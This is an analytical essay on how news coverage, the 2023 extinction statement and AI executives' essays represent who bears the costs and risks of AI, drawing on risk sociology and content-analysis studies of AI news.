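# How popular accounts of advanced AI represent who bears its costs and risks

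## What does it mean to ask who bears the costs of advanced AI?

Most people learn about advanced artificial intelligence from popular accounts: news reports, films, documentaries, bestselling books, and the essays and speeches of company leaders. The people who make these accounts must choose whose losses and gains to show, and whom to leave out. Communication scholars and sociologists have developed a small vocabulary for studying those choices.

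Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025), a critique of common stories about AI, lists creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions among the things people expect of AGI. Defining AGI by what it can do suits a discussion of costs better, because a machine can take over a worker's job whether or not it has feelings. Rehak also complains that people now call almost anything digital "AI", even table reservation systems, so a story about the costs of "AI" may be about an ordinary program or a machine nobody has built.

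A frame is the selection and emphasis through which an account presents a problem, who causes it and who suffers from it. Scholars had used the idea for years, often loosely, before the communication scholar Robert Entman proposed a common definition in 1993. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) still uses that definition to study British news about generative AI. Two of the frames in that coverage, "Revolutionary" and "Human-Like", direct attention to the machine and leave open who bears its costs. Framing affects how people see an issue, whereas agenda-setting is the influence of media attention on which issues they think important.

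What an account says, what is true, and what the audience believes are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. A researcher can code and count the contents of a thousand articles, a method called content analysis, without learning who really lost a job or what readers came to think.

### The same total, a different story

A distributional effect is the way gains and losses fall across groups, as distinct from their total. Suppose a new technology imposes a cost of 100 on a town of 100 people. If the cost is spread evenly, everyone loses 1. If it falls on five residents, each of them loses 20 and the other 95 lose nothing. The total is 100 and the average is 1 in both cases, but in the second, a reporter who interviews one resident at random has a one-in-twenty chance of finding someone who lost anything.

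If the technology also brings in 150, shared equally among all 100 residents at 1.5 each, the town as a whole is ahead by 50 however the cost is distributed. If the cost is spread evenly, every resident is ahead by 0.5. If it falls on five residents, the other 95 are ahead by 1.5 each and the five are behind by 18.5 each. The 95 could fully compensate the five by giving up a little less than 1 each, and would still be ahead. Whether they do so is a political question, but "the benefits outweigh the costs" is true of the town either way.

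The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) made the same point in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*. In his example, two men have two apples and one eats both, so on average each has eaten one. Beck was criticizing a report in which German environmental experts found the population's exposure to lead harmless on average, but in the next sentence mentioned dangerous concentrations in children living near industrial emitters.

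Comparisons over time can also mislead. If the cost in the town drops from 100 to 50 and the same five people still bear all of it, each loses 10 instead of 20. An optimist can accurately report that the gap between them and their neighbours has halved, and a pessimist can accurately report that their share of the cost hasn't changed.

### Exposure and vulnerability

People can suffer from a danger for different reasons. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, separates the hazard from exposure and vulnerability. For a person or group, exposure is how likely they are to encounter the harm, and vulnerability is how badly it would hurt them if they did.

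McGowan and Bambra (2022), in *COVID-19 mortality and deprivation*, point out that people in poorer areas more often held jobs they could not do from home, which raised their exposure to the virus. They also had more heart and respiratory disease, which raised their vulnerability. But exposure and vulnerability can be highest in different places. Two Brazilian studies in that review, both from the first months of the pandemic, found that infection risk was higher in high-income areas while death rates were higher in deprived ones. A journalist mapping infections would therefore have identified different victims from one mapping deaths.

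Exposure and its effects are easier to separate for air pollution, because researchers can compare what the same extra dose does to different people. *Estimating the causal effect of annual PM2.5 exposure on mortality rates* covers about 15.4 million mostly elderly people in the north-eastern and mid-Atlantic United States. PM2.5 is fine particulate matter, the main harmful ingredient of smog. An additional 3 micrograms per cubic metre was associated with a rise in mortality rates of 4.04% overall, 5.99% among people eligible for Medicaid (public insurance for those on low incomes) and 10.10% among Black people.

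### Is smog democratic?

Some dangers seem too widely shared for the question of who bears them to apply. As Beck put it, "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic." People can acquire wealth and keep it from others, but toxins travel on the wind and through the food chain, and rich and poor households draw water from the same pipe. Beck also described a boomerang effect, in which modern risks eventually harm those who produce or profit from them. Intensive farming ruins the farmer's own soil, and a power station lowers the price of nearby land. Nuclear war was the extreme case, since it destroys the aggressor too.

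Beck's view was less naive than the slogan suggests. In the same chapter, he acknowledges that wealth gathers at the top and risks at the bottom, and that cheap housing near factories gets the worst pollution. He argued that as the risks grew, people would have fewer private ways to escape them.

Replies have come from sociologists and from environmental justice, the field that studies how pollution and other environmental burdens fall by race and income. In *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, Mythen (2005) objects that risks rarely boomerang on the people who create them, because affluent people can pay to avoid them. Mythen's example is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where poor and mostly Black residents had no transport out of the city.

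Studies of real air pollution in the United States support this. Tessum, Paolella and colleagues (2021), in *PM2.5 polluters disproportionately and systemically affect people of color*, modelled exposure to fine particles from 5,434 types of source. They estimated that exposure was 14% above the national average for people of colour, 21% above it for Black people and 8% below it for white people. Most source types affected people of colour disproportionately at every level of income. Bekbulat, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PM2.5 air pollution inequities in the US by sector and state*, tracked gaps in exposure from 2002 to 2019. For industrial emissions in the median state, the gap between Black residents and the whole population narrowed from 0.14 to 0.11 micrograms per cubic metre. In relative terms it stayed at about 12%, so, as in the town example, the overall burden fell but the same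 people still bore more than their share.

The same study also supports Beck in part, because the corresponding gap for low-income people was only about half a percent. Beck's claim was about class, and American industrial smog is fairly close to democratic if we consider only exposure by income. The claim fails on race, and also on vulnerability, because the same dose does more damage to people on Medicaid. *Invisible exposure, visible harm*, a review of air pollution and heart disease, reports mixed findings on income and exposure from Europe and Asia. So "seldom" is about right in the environmental-justice reply, where "never" would be too strong.

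Beck later rejected the reading of his work that critics had attacked. In *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community* (2013), he claims that global risks make inequality more radical and that "class" is too soft a category to capture it. In *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis*, Curran (2018) judges that Beck's influence on the study of class did not come mainly from wide acceptance of his original claims.

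Writers on catastrophe often argue that human extinction would affect everyone, so Ulrich Beck's slogan "smog is democratic" still matters for AI. But the costs of a lost job or a noisy data centre fall on particular people.

### Six questions

Entman's account of framing covers part of what a reader needs to ask. In *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a frame defines a problem by what some agent is doing and "with what costs and benefits", then identifies causes and passes moral judgment. Beck adds two concerns. First, people cannot see or smell many modern risks and depend on experts to tell them, which gives power to those who define the risks, including scientists, lawyers and the mass media. Second, people do not choose these risks as they choose a purchase. Beck compared them to status in medieval society, which people were born into. Together, these ideas give six questions to ask about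 any popular account.

- Who is harmed? The answer may be a named group, "humanity", or nobody in particular.
- Who gains, including anyone who sells the remedy?
- When does the harm arrive?
- By what route does it get from the machine to the person, and whose decisions lie along the way?
- Who speaks, and on what authority?
- Who could refuse, whether by stopping the system, moving away or paying for protection?

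None of these questions has a right answer. An account can be fair and important and still leave most of them open, as a very short example shows.

### One sentence from 2023

In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies and many researchers and public figures signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement argues in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" deserves priority worldwide, as do other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the plainest kind of existential risk, a term that also includes a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

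A reader can infer from the word "extinction" that everyone would be harmed, though the sentence names no groups and gives no date. It describes the source of the risk only as "from AI", without mentioning a mechanism or a developer, so the danger seems to come from the technology by itself. The sentence doesn't mention anyone who gains, and it doesn't indicate who should do the mitigating or who might be able to say no.

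The easiest question for readers to answer is who speaks, because the signatories' names take up nearly the whole page. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, head the list. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic come next, and further down are a member of Congress, a climate scientist and a former United Nations disarmament official. The page groups them all under two labels, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which reflect their status rather than what they could lose. Readers have to notice from the job titles that some signatories run the companies building the technology they warn about.

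The organisers gave more detail in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment", and called on the AI industry and governments to confront the threat to human existence as well. The organisers' message therefore included what are usually called immediate harms, those that AI already causes or is about to cause, but the statement itself, a single sentence that newspapers could print whole, left them out.

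### When a silence counts as an omission

Every account selects what to include and leaves out nearly everything else, so the absence of a group does not by itself show that the account is flawed. A critic also needs a standard for what the account should include. There are at least three such standards, and applying them to the same text can lead to different judgments.

One standard for judging an account is its own purpose. The Center for AI Safety explained in a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted was more than twice as long as the statement itself, that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to make that easier and to show how many experts shared the concern. By this standard, omitting workers and polluted neighbourhoods is not a fault, because a longer list of harms would have given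 the signatories more to disagree about. The weakness of the standard is that authors choose their own purpose, so a chief executive who sets out to describe only the benefits of AI cannot be faulted for leaving out its costs.

The measured distribution of harm is a stricter test where measurements exist, as they do for pandemics. McGowan and Bambra found higher COVID-19 death rates in disadvantaged areas in 86 of 95 studies. Yet the refrain in 2020 was "we are all in this together". People had once called the 1918 influenza "The Great Leveller", as *COVID-19 incidence and outcome by affluence/deprivation across three pandemic waves in Ireland* notes, but later research found that it too had hit poorer populations harder. For nuclear war there are only models, and their results differ. *Extinction of the human species* cites one estimate of more than five billion deaths from a war between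 Russia and the United States, along with another team's much milder forecast, and describes direct extinction as unlikely. Jehn and colleagues find that regions would fare very differently, with Australia resilient to the widest range of catastrophes, though no place is resilient to all of them.

Unlike extinction, both of the dangers the statement uses as comparisons leave survivors, and who survives depends partly on wealth and place. The statement omits this difference, but the omission is small because the signatories were comparing the risks as priorities and made no claim about who suffers from each. No one can measure how the harm from extinction by AI is distributed, because it has not happened. Critics who judge forecasts by the distribution of harm are arguing from analogy, and should say which analogy they are using.

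The remaining standard is what audiences need to know to make a decision, which depends on the decision. For a reader wondering whether serious people worry about AI at all, the list of names is almost enough. A legislator weighing a licensing law for AI companies would also need to know how the harm is supposed to come about, who could be made to stop it, and who would pay for mitigation. The standard applies to coverage as a whole as well as to single texts. Mythen suggests that spectacular one-off events are easier to report than continuing poverty, and that this may have skewed public concern. Only evidence from audiences can test this claim about agenda-setting.

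## Which costs does the news report, and whose voices does it quote?

Communication researchers have collected tens of thousands of news articles about AI and sorted them by type of risk, tone, frame and speaker. The studies described here show how often South African outlets report economic harm and how rarely American newspapers quoted activists. None of them sorts articles by victim, so a reader has to piece together from examples which groups the press shows as harmed.

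The research is also young. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, says there is relatively little large-scale work on AI discourse. Several of the most careful studies cover the years before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI news coverage jumped.

### Counting harms in six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most detailed count of risks. The three researchers thought that AI risk assessors focus too much on the technology and too little on what happens when the public encounters it, and that journalism could fill the gap. Their sample covers English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024.

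The researchers started with 40 search terms. Thirty-one came from common phrases in *New York Times* articles about AI, and nine from news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, and found 921,057 links. They kept the 178,172 links to recognised news sites, dropping aggregators and press-release distributors. Their software could read 31,252 of those articles, or 17.5%. The rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page.

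GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did most of the reading. It first marked whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad, and found one in 20,935 articles. It then wrote a one-sentence summary of every negative effect, which produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles, or about three per article. Finally, it put each harm into one of seven categories:

- discrimination and toxicity
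- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction, which means relying too much on AI or losing control of one's own decisions
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- safety failures and limitations of AI systems

These categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks by academics, companies and governments.

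The researchers checked each step against their own judgement. On 300 hand-labelled articles, the model scored 0.82 at spotting effects, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers judged 48 of 50 sets of summaries accurate. The model scored 0.90 on the seven categories, with human-computer interaction the weakest at 0.76. These are good results for a sorting task of this size. But the researchers found an effect in 77% of the hand-labelled articles, while the model found one in only 67% of the full set, so it may have missed some.

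The percentages that follow must be shares of the 12,385 articles in which the model detected some harm, about 40% of the 31,252 it processed. The paper describes them as shares of each country's articles, but the totals are too high for that. Across all 31,252 articles, the harms would average 1.18 per article, so the category percentages could add up to about 118% on average. Five of the seven American percentages already add up to 128%. The 37.3% given for American articles reporting a socioeconomic or environmental harm is therefore probably nearer 15% of all American AI articles.

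| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

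News in South Africa and the United States reports socioeconomic and environmental harm most often. In the other four countries, the most reported category is malicious use, which includes disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation. The difference affects whose decisions a reader would see as connecting the AI system to the person harmed. Stories about malicious use involve a wrongdoer, usually someone outside the company that built the system, and almost anyone online could be the target. Economic harm can happen without a wrongdoer, for example when an employer uses a product exactly as the seller intended.

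Allaham and colleagues suggest that the South African figures may reflect the importance of social justice in African debates, and that apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why South African and Israeli outlets report discrimination most. They say they lack the local expertise to go further. The samples outside the United States are also small. American outlets supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles, and the remaining 4,500 or so came from just 36 outlets across the other five countries. One busy news site could therefore account for much of a country's figure.

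### The same category, opposite victims

For the American articles, the researchers added a political rating for each outlet from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website that grades news sources. Right-biased outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harm least, in 25.7% of their articles. Right-centre outlets reported it most, in 40.2%, and left-biased outlets reported it in 36.7%. The widest gap was therefore between two groups of outlets on the American right. However, the figure for right-biased outlets is based on relatively few articles, about 460, or 5.8% of the American total.

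Right-biased outlets reported discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles, and left-biased outlets in 24.9%. The paper's examples show that the two groups covered different kinds of complaint, so the higher figure does not mean that right-biased outlets worried more about the groups that civil-rights law protects. Right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour, that ChatGPT's training made it unfair to conservatives, and that moderation software flagged insults to women more readily than the same insults to men. Left-biased outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour, and that police arrested a woman eight months pregnant after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect.

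So outlets on the two sides disagree mainly about who the victim is, and the category doesn't show this. A wrongful arrest also counts the same under it as an inaccurate picture of an eighteenth-century politician.

Malicious use shows a similar split, appearing in 43.1% of right-biased articles and 36.2% of left-biased ones. On the right, the feared culprit was often a government that would use AI to remove conservative opinion from the internet, while on the left it was extremists spreading conspiracy theories about elections. Misinformation got nearly equal attention, at 20.8% on the right and 21.6% on the left.

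When covering safety failures, right-biased outlets wrote about extinction and the loss of human control, while left-biased outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails users could easily break. When covering dependence on AI, right-biased outlets wrote about loneliness, while left-biased outlets wrote about doctors who put patients at risk by accepting a program's output without checking it.

American patterns may not hold elsewhere. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. A later study of British headlines about AI and ChatGPT found no strong polarisation.

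### What the categories hide

The category that leads in South Africa and the United States combines inequality, economic and cultural effects, and damage to the environment. A translator's lost income and a family's water shortage would count as the same kind of harm. Two countries could have the same percentage in this category even if the press in one never mentioned pollution.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a wider study by the same team, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, separates the two. It covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries over the same period, and the model found 47,731 harms in 16,312 of them. For this study, the researchers derived six categories from the harms in the articles. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and, lastly, environmental risks.

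When environmental harm was counted separately, it ranked below even existential risk. This suggests that the six-country study's category of socioeconomic and environmental harm was mostly socioeconomic. The two studies are not independent, because they used the same database, overlapping search terms and the same language model. Both also end in October 2024, so they miss much of the recent reporting on data centres. The category "societal risks" is no more precise about who is harmed than the one it replaced.

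The missing count would not be hard to make. The instructions to GPT-4o in the six-country study defined an impact as something that affects "individuals, organizations, communities, or society", but the researchers did not have the model record which of these each harm affected. The 36,793 summary sentences must often name the people affected, so a researcher could sort them by victim with the same method.

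The percentages have two further limits. An article counts once whether it devotes 2,000 words to a harm or half a sentence near the end. The sample also includes only free articles. If subscription newspapers report different harms, the national figures are off by an unknown amount, although a free-news sample may be closer to what most people see.

### Who gets to speak

People can appear in the news as victims without getting a chance to speak. Media scholars say a person has "standing" when they argue for themselves in the news rather than only being discussed by others. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, measured standing in 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022, drawn from one quality newspaper and one tabloid each in Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven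 trained coders looked for every interpretation of AI in each article and recorded who put it forward.

Journalists put forward 62.6% of the interpretations. Business figures supplied 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, experts from outside science 6.3% and politicians 3.2%. Interest groups, ordinary citizens, and the military and judiciary together supplied the remaining 3%. Business figures and scientists supplied about two-thirds of the interpretations that did not come from journalists.

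Zai and colleagues then used software to analyse the same coverage. Politicians ranked first with 32.8%, and journalists fell to 14.6%. The software counted names that were the subject of a sentence, and a newspaper may write that a minister visited a laboratory without reporting anything the minister said about AI. Whether politicians or executives appear to "dominate" AI coverage can therefore depend on whether researchers counted speakers or names.

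Neither method recorded people who appear in an article but don't speak in it. That was sensible for a study of speakers, but it means that if an article described a hundred laid-off workers and quoted only their former employer, the data would include only the employer.

*Selective Perspectives*, Hanna Barakat's study of a sample of *New York Times* articles about AI, found a stronger tilt towards industry. The articles date from January to March 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry and 6% for civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper often presented people from industry as "experts" and people from universities and civil society as "outside experts", usually as critics or sceptics. The 67% cannot be compared with the 13.4% for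 business figures in Zai's study, because Barakat counted the people quoted and Zai's team counted interpretations, most of which came from journalists. Barakat's sample also covers only three months at one newspaper, and the study was part of a project to investigate industry influence.

### Do sources change the story?

Quoting more executives matters more if the choice of sources changes what articles say. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether it does, using 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, so the study shows how leading American newspapers covered AI just before ChatGPT was released.

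Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article, including whether it gave more prominence to benefits or to costs. The researchers also noted whether the people quoted had a stake in the product. They counted company staff as having a stake, and also university researchers who were building the system, since an inventor may hope for funding or be attached to the work.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
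|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% |
| Only people with no investment, or nobody | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% |

The pattern is strong, but it doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and a reporter investigating a faulty product will look for its critics. In both cases the topic may have set the tone before the reporter contacted any sources. Journalists could also be critical without help from their sources. Among the articles that quoted only invested people, 38% of those in the *New York Times* still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Times* articles did so mostly because the writers voiced their own objections.

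The mix of newspapers also affects the overall balance. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. But the *Wall Street Journal*, by far the most positive of the three newspapers, published 100 of the 208 articles. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% and 40%.

Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which stressed costs. Company or business figures appeared in 155 articles, government figures and politicians in 35, and former company employees in 32.

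The most common cost was that AI did not work very well, which 53% of the articles mentioned. That cost falls mainly on the people who buy or use a product. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27% of the articles, and bias, marginalisation and inequality in 25%. The inequality figure is the closest the study comes to counting harmed groups, though it does not show which groups.

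Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job loss, even though it had been a prominent fear in the 2010s. A few mentioned a threat to human existence. Environmental benefits of AI appeared in 8% of the articles, while no single environmental cost reached 5%. Anyone who relied on these three newspapers in early 2022 would have learned a lot about clumsy software and biased algorithms, but very little about who might lose a job or live near the computers that run AI. Stories about AI and jobs have multiplied since then, so the figure of five isn't a reliable guide to coverage today.

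### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent counts come from CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring to public relations departments. Its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) analysed 12,000 articles from 2025, published by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. It rated 57% of all the coverage positive, and 69% of the coverage of AI investment. Positive coverage rose around product launches, conferences and funding announcements, and fell between them. OpenAI's Sam Altman received a third of the attention given to AI leaders, and Elon Musk received 27%.

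CARMA's least clear figure is the 43% it gives for chief executives. The company reports that they "account for 43% of all top commentator groups", whereas Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, presents the 43% as their share in promoting AI's benefits, ahead of academics at 26% and regulators at 20%. Marketing-Interactive also names creators as a main source of fear and pushback. The two claims about chief executives agree only in placing them first. Middle East AI News's *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* adds that chief executives were the most consistently positive group.

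CARMA also reports that after February 2025, articles increasingly held AI companies and their users responsible, and governments less so. That month, several governments restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Musk and OpenAI fought in public. This shift concerns who should prevent harm, so it doesn't show who suffers it.

CARMA's follow-up, *Perceptions of AI* (2026), covers 6,006 articles published in 45 markets from January to June 2026. According to Communicate Online's *AI is no longer just a tool*, attention moved from productivity towards national strategy, including technological sovereignty, national security and export controls. This shift could make it harder to see who bears AI's costs. An article about whether a country is falling behind in AI describes gains and losses for the country as a whole, which can hide losses to particular people, as the town's total hid the five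 unlucky residents in the earlier example.

Academic studies of recent coverage have not filled the gap. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examines 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 for volume, sentiment, sources, entities, themes and framing. Graves-Sandriman sorts British coverage into four families of frames: how the writer conceives of the technology, how new it seems, what using it is like, and how the writer evaluates it. *Representations of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Pakistani newspapers, covers quantity, topics, sentiment and frames. A story that mentions harm could fall under any of these headings, but none of the studies has a separate heading for the person harmed.

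### News in poorer countries

Most research on AI news is about rich countries, and much of it covers a handful of British and American newspapers. The one large study of Africa, *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025), analysed 724 online articles from 26 African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023. South Africa and Nigeria had produced 73% of the articles with AI in the headline, so the researchers limited the share from the largest producers to give smaller countries more weight.

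Technology sections carried 36% of the articles and business sections 19%. Much of the material came from abroad. The French news agency AFP wrote 15% of the articles, including one that ran in South Sudan under the headline "AI robots at UN reckon they could run the world better". Research Snipers, a website about gadgets and technology companies, supplied 13%, including a piece on real estate analysis for a Libyan newspaper. Another 9% were press releases from companies and other organisations.

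Western authors wrote fewer of the articles in the study than African authors did, although the abstract states that "Western authors dominate" the coverage. African journalists, outlets and content creators wrote 29% of the articles, and the researchers list another 4% separately under African news organisations. Western organisations and journalists wrote 26%, and Asian organisations 12%. Foreign authors as a whole wrote more than African ones.

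Nkoala's team also read the articles closely. Hopeful articles promised better farming, healthcare and small businesses. Others warned of a jobs "bloodbath", of artists losing income to imitations, and of criminals using AI for sexual extortion. The team did not count how often workers, artists or targets of extortion appeared as victims, but judged that optimism outweighed worry. The 60 most frequent words included "he" and "his" but no feminine pronoun, and the word "Africa" was scarce. An African reader could follow AI news regularly and find few articles about how AI might harm people nearby.

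In DW Akademie's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026), produced with the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, reporters describe overstretched newsrooms and editors who resist commissioning technology stories. Vendors fill the gap with their own optimistic accounts. Unintended consequences often go unreported unless a newsroom pays for an investigation, as happened with a report on CCTV surveillance. If this is right, costs are missing from the news partly because they are expensive to investigate, while press releases about benefits are free.

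This finding and the high South African figure for socioeconomic harm in the six-country study can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Allaham's team removed sites that distribute press releases, and its percentages cover only articles that reported some harm. A country's press could rarely report harm but write mostly about the economy when it does.

*Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) compared 836 English-language articles with 826 Spanish-language ones from Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain, most of them from the early 2020s. Corporate investment and market competition were central to the English coverage and had no direct counterpart in the Spanish. Automation, job displacement and labour conflict were more prominent in the Spanish articles. Sustainability appeared as a distinct topic only in the English ones.

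The contrast makes sense if newspapers write about what is near them. The largest technology companies and their investors are in the English-speaking world, while people in many Spanish-speaking countries encounter AI mainly when it is introduced at work. But the method may explain part of the contrast. Paganoni and Becerra took the Spanish articles from the newspapers' own search engines, which favoured recent stories, and the English ones mostly from a commercial archive reaching back to 2019. Also, two of the nine Spanish-language outlets are in Spain, a relatively wealthy country.

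### Hype or doom?

Critics accuse the press of both advertising AI and frightening people about it. The accusation of hype comes in large part from a 2018 study of British coverage by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of the articles in the study were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

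Later evidence supports part of this. Business voices are still prominent, and CARMA's figures for 2025 lean positive. But a positive article is not necessarily hype. Vicsek and colleagues use the word only for grand promises of revolution at a time of rising media attention. The few they found usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common, and some *Wall Street Journal* articles were about the hype itself. About 90% of the articles focused on present uses.

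The charge that news coverage of AI dwells on doom has weaker support. The best evidence for it comes from early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines in which only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. But the other headlines may have been neutral, or may have warned about problems such as students cheating. In the 27-country study, existential risk ranked fifth of six categories. Fear of losing control of AI is also not new. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites an earlier study of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found that this fear grew alongside hopes for healthcare.

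The measured tone of coverage can also depend on whether people or software code the articles. In the study by Zai and colleagues, human readers found more favourable than unfavourable positions in discussions of progress and of the economy, while software found the reverse in the same articles. The researchers attributed the difference to context that the software missed. A report on a new cancer test, for example, repeats the word "cancer" but is still good news. Human judgement seems more reliable here, which is a reason to treat large automated counts of sentiment with caution, whether they show favourable or unfavourable coverage.

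Taken together, the counts show a press that is moderately favourable to AI, interested mostly in present products, and willing to report harm in a large minority of articles. Neither accusation fits such a press well. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen make a different criticism. They studied the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a good deal of conflict and uncertainty in all three newspapers, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over what AI should become. They also found that comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common. All three newspapers assumed that AI's impact is unavoidable, even if nobody knows what it will be. The researchers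 call this "open-ended technological inevitability".

An article can criticize AI and still make that assumption, for example by presenting job losses and biased software as problems that people can prepare for but not prevent. Magalhães argues that journalists have served the interests of large technology companies in this way, and that they could have given more space to people who have long called for radical resistance. Those people are the most likely to ask who could refuse, but journalists seldom quoted them in the American newspapers that Vicsek's team and Barakat studied.

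## Whom do AI company leaders say will gain and pay?

In the 2025 news coverage that CARMA analysed, chief executives were the most consistently positive commentators. A news report can quote only a little of what they say, so their own essays are a better guide to whom they expect to gain from AI and whom they expect to pay. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic post essays for general readers on their personal websites. According to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), nearly 600,000 people read one of Altman's.

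### Altman's promise to everyone

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that the 2030s will bring abundant intelligence and energy, faster science, and robots that build other robots. The people who benefit are nearly always "we", as in "we'll all get better stuff". He mentions losers in half a sentence, listing "whole classes of jobs going away" among the "very hard parts" of the change, but doesn't say which jobs. In the rest of that sentence, he predicts that the world will get rich so quickly that people can seriously consider policies that were out of reach before. He doesn't describe these policies or say who would pay for them.

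The gains would also arrive before the support, so people who lost their jobs early could wait a long time for help. Altman expects striking changes by 2030, but he expects a new social contract to come gradually, through steps that will look big "in a few decades". He takes comfort from the industrial revolution, after which people found new things to do. Later generations did find new work, but not every weaver who lost a trade was able to.

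Altman comes closest to a remedy when he proposes to make superintelligence cheap, give many people access to it and keep any single person, company or country from controlling too much of it. He would do this once researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want. Cheap access would help people who can use AI to earn more, but it would do less for a translator whose clients can use the same AI themselves.

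He writes that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, as much as an oven uses in a little over a second, and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. Like the average loss in the town of 100 people, these figures don't show where the burden falls. Readers can't tell from them how much water all the queries use together or which places supply it.

Ars Technica summed up the thesis of Altman's essay as "AI is all upside", which is a little unfair, since he also writes that the industry still has to solve its safety problems. thezvi's narrower complaint, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, is that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be.

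### Amodei on poor countries and junior office workers

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei is far more specific about who gains. He expects what he calls powerful AI to defeat most diseases, cure most mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries within five to ten years of its arrival. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest.

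By his own estimates, the gains might still be uneven. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in that time. For incomes, he describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. He puts output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. At 20% a year, and with no growth in population, the African figure would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is about a sixth of the American figure at the start.

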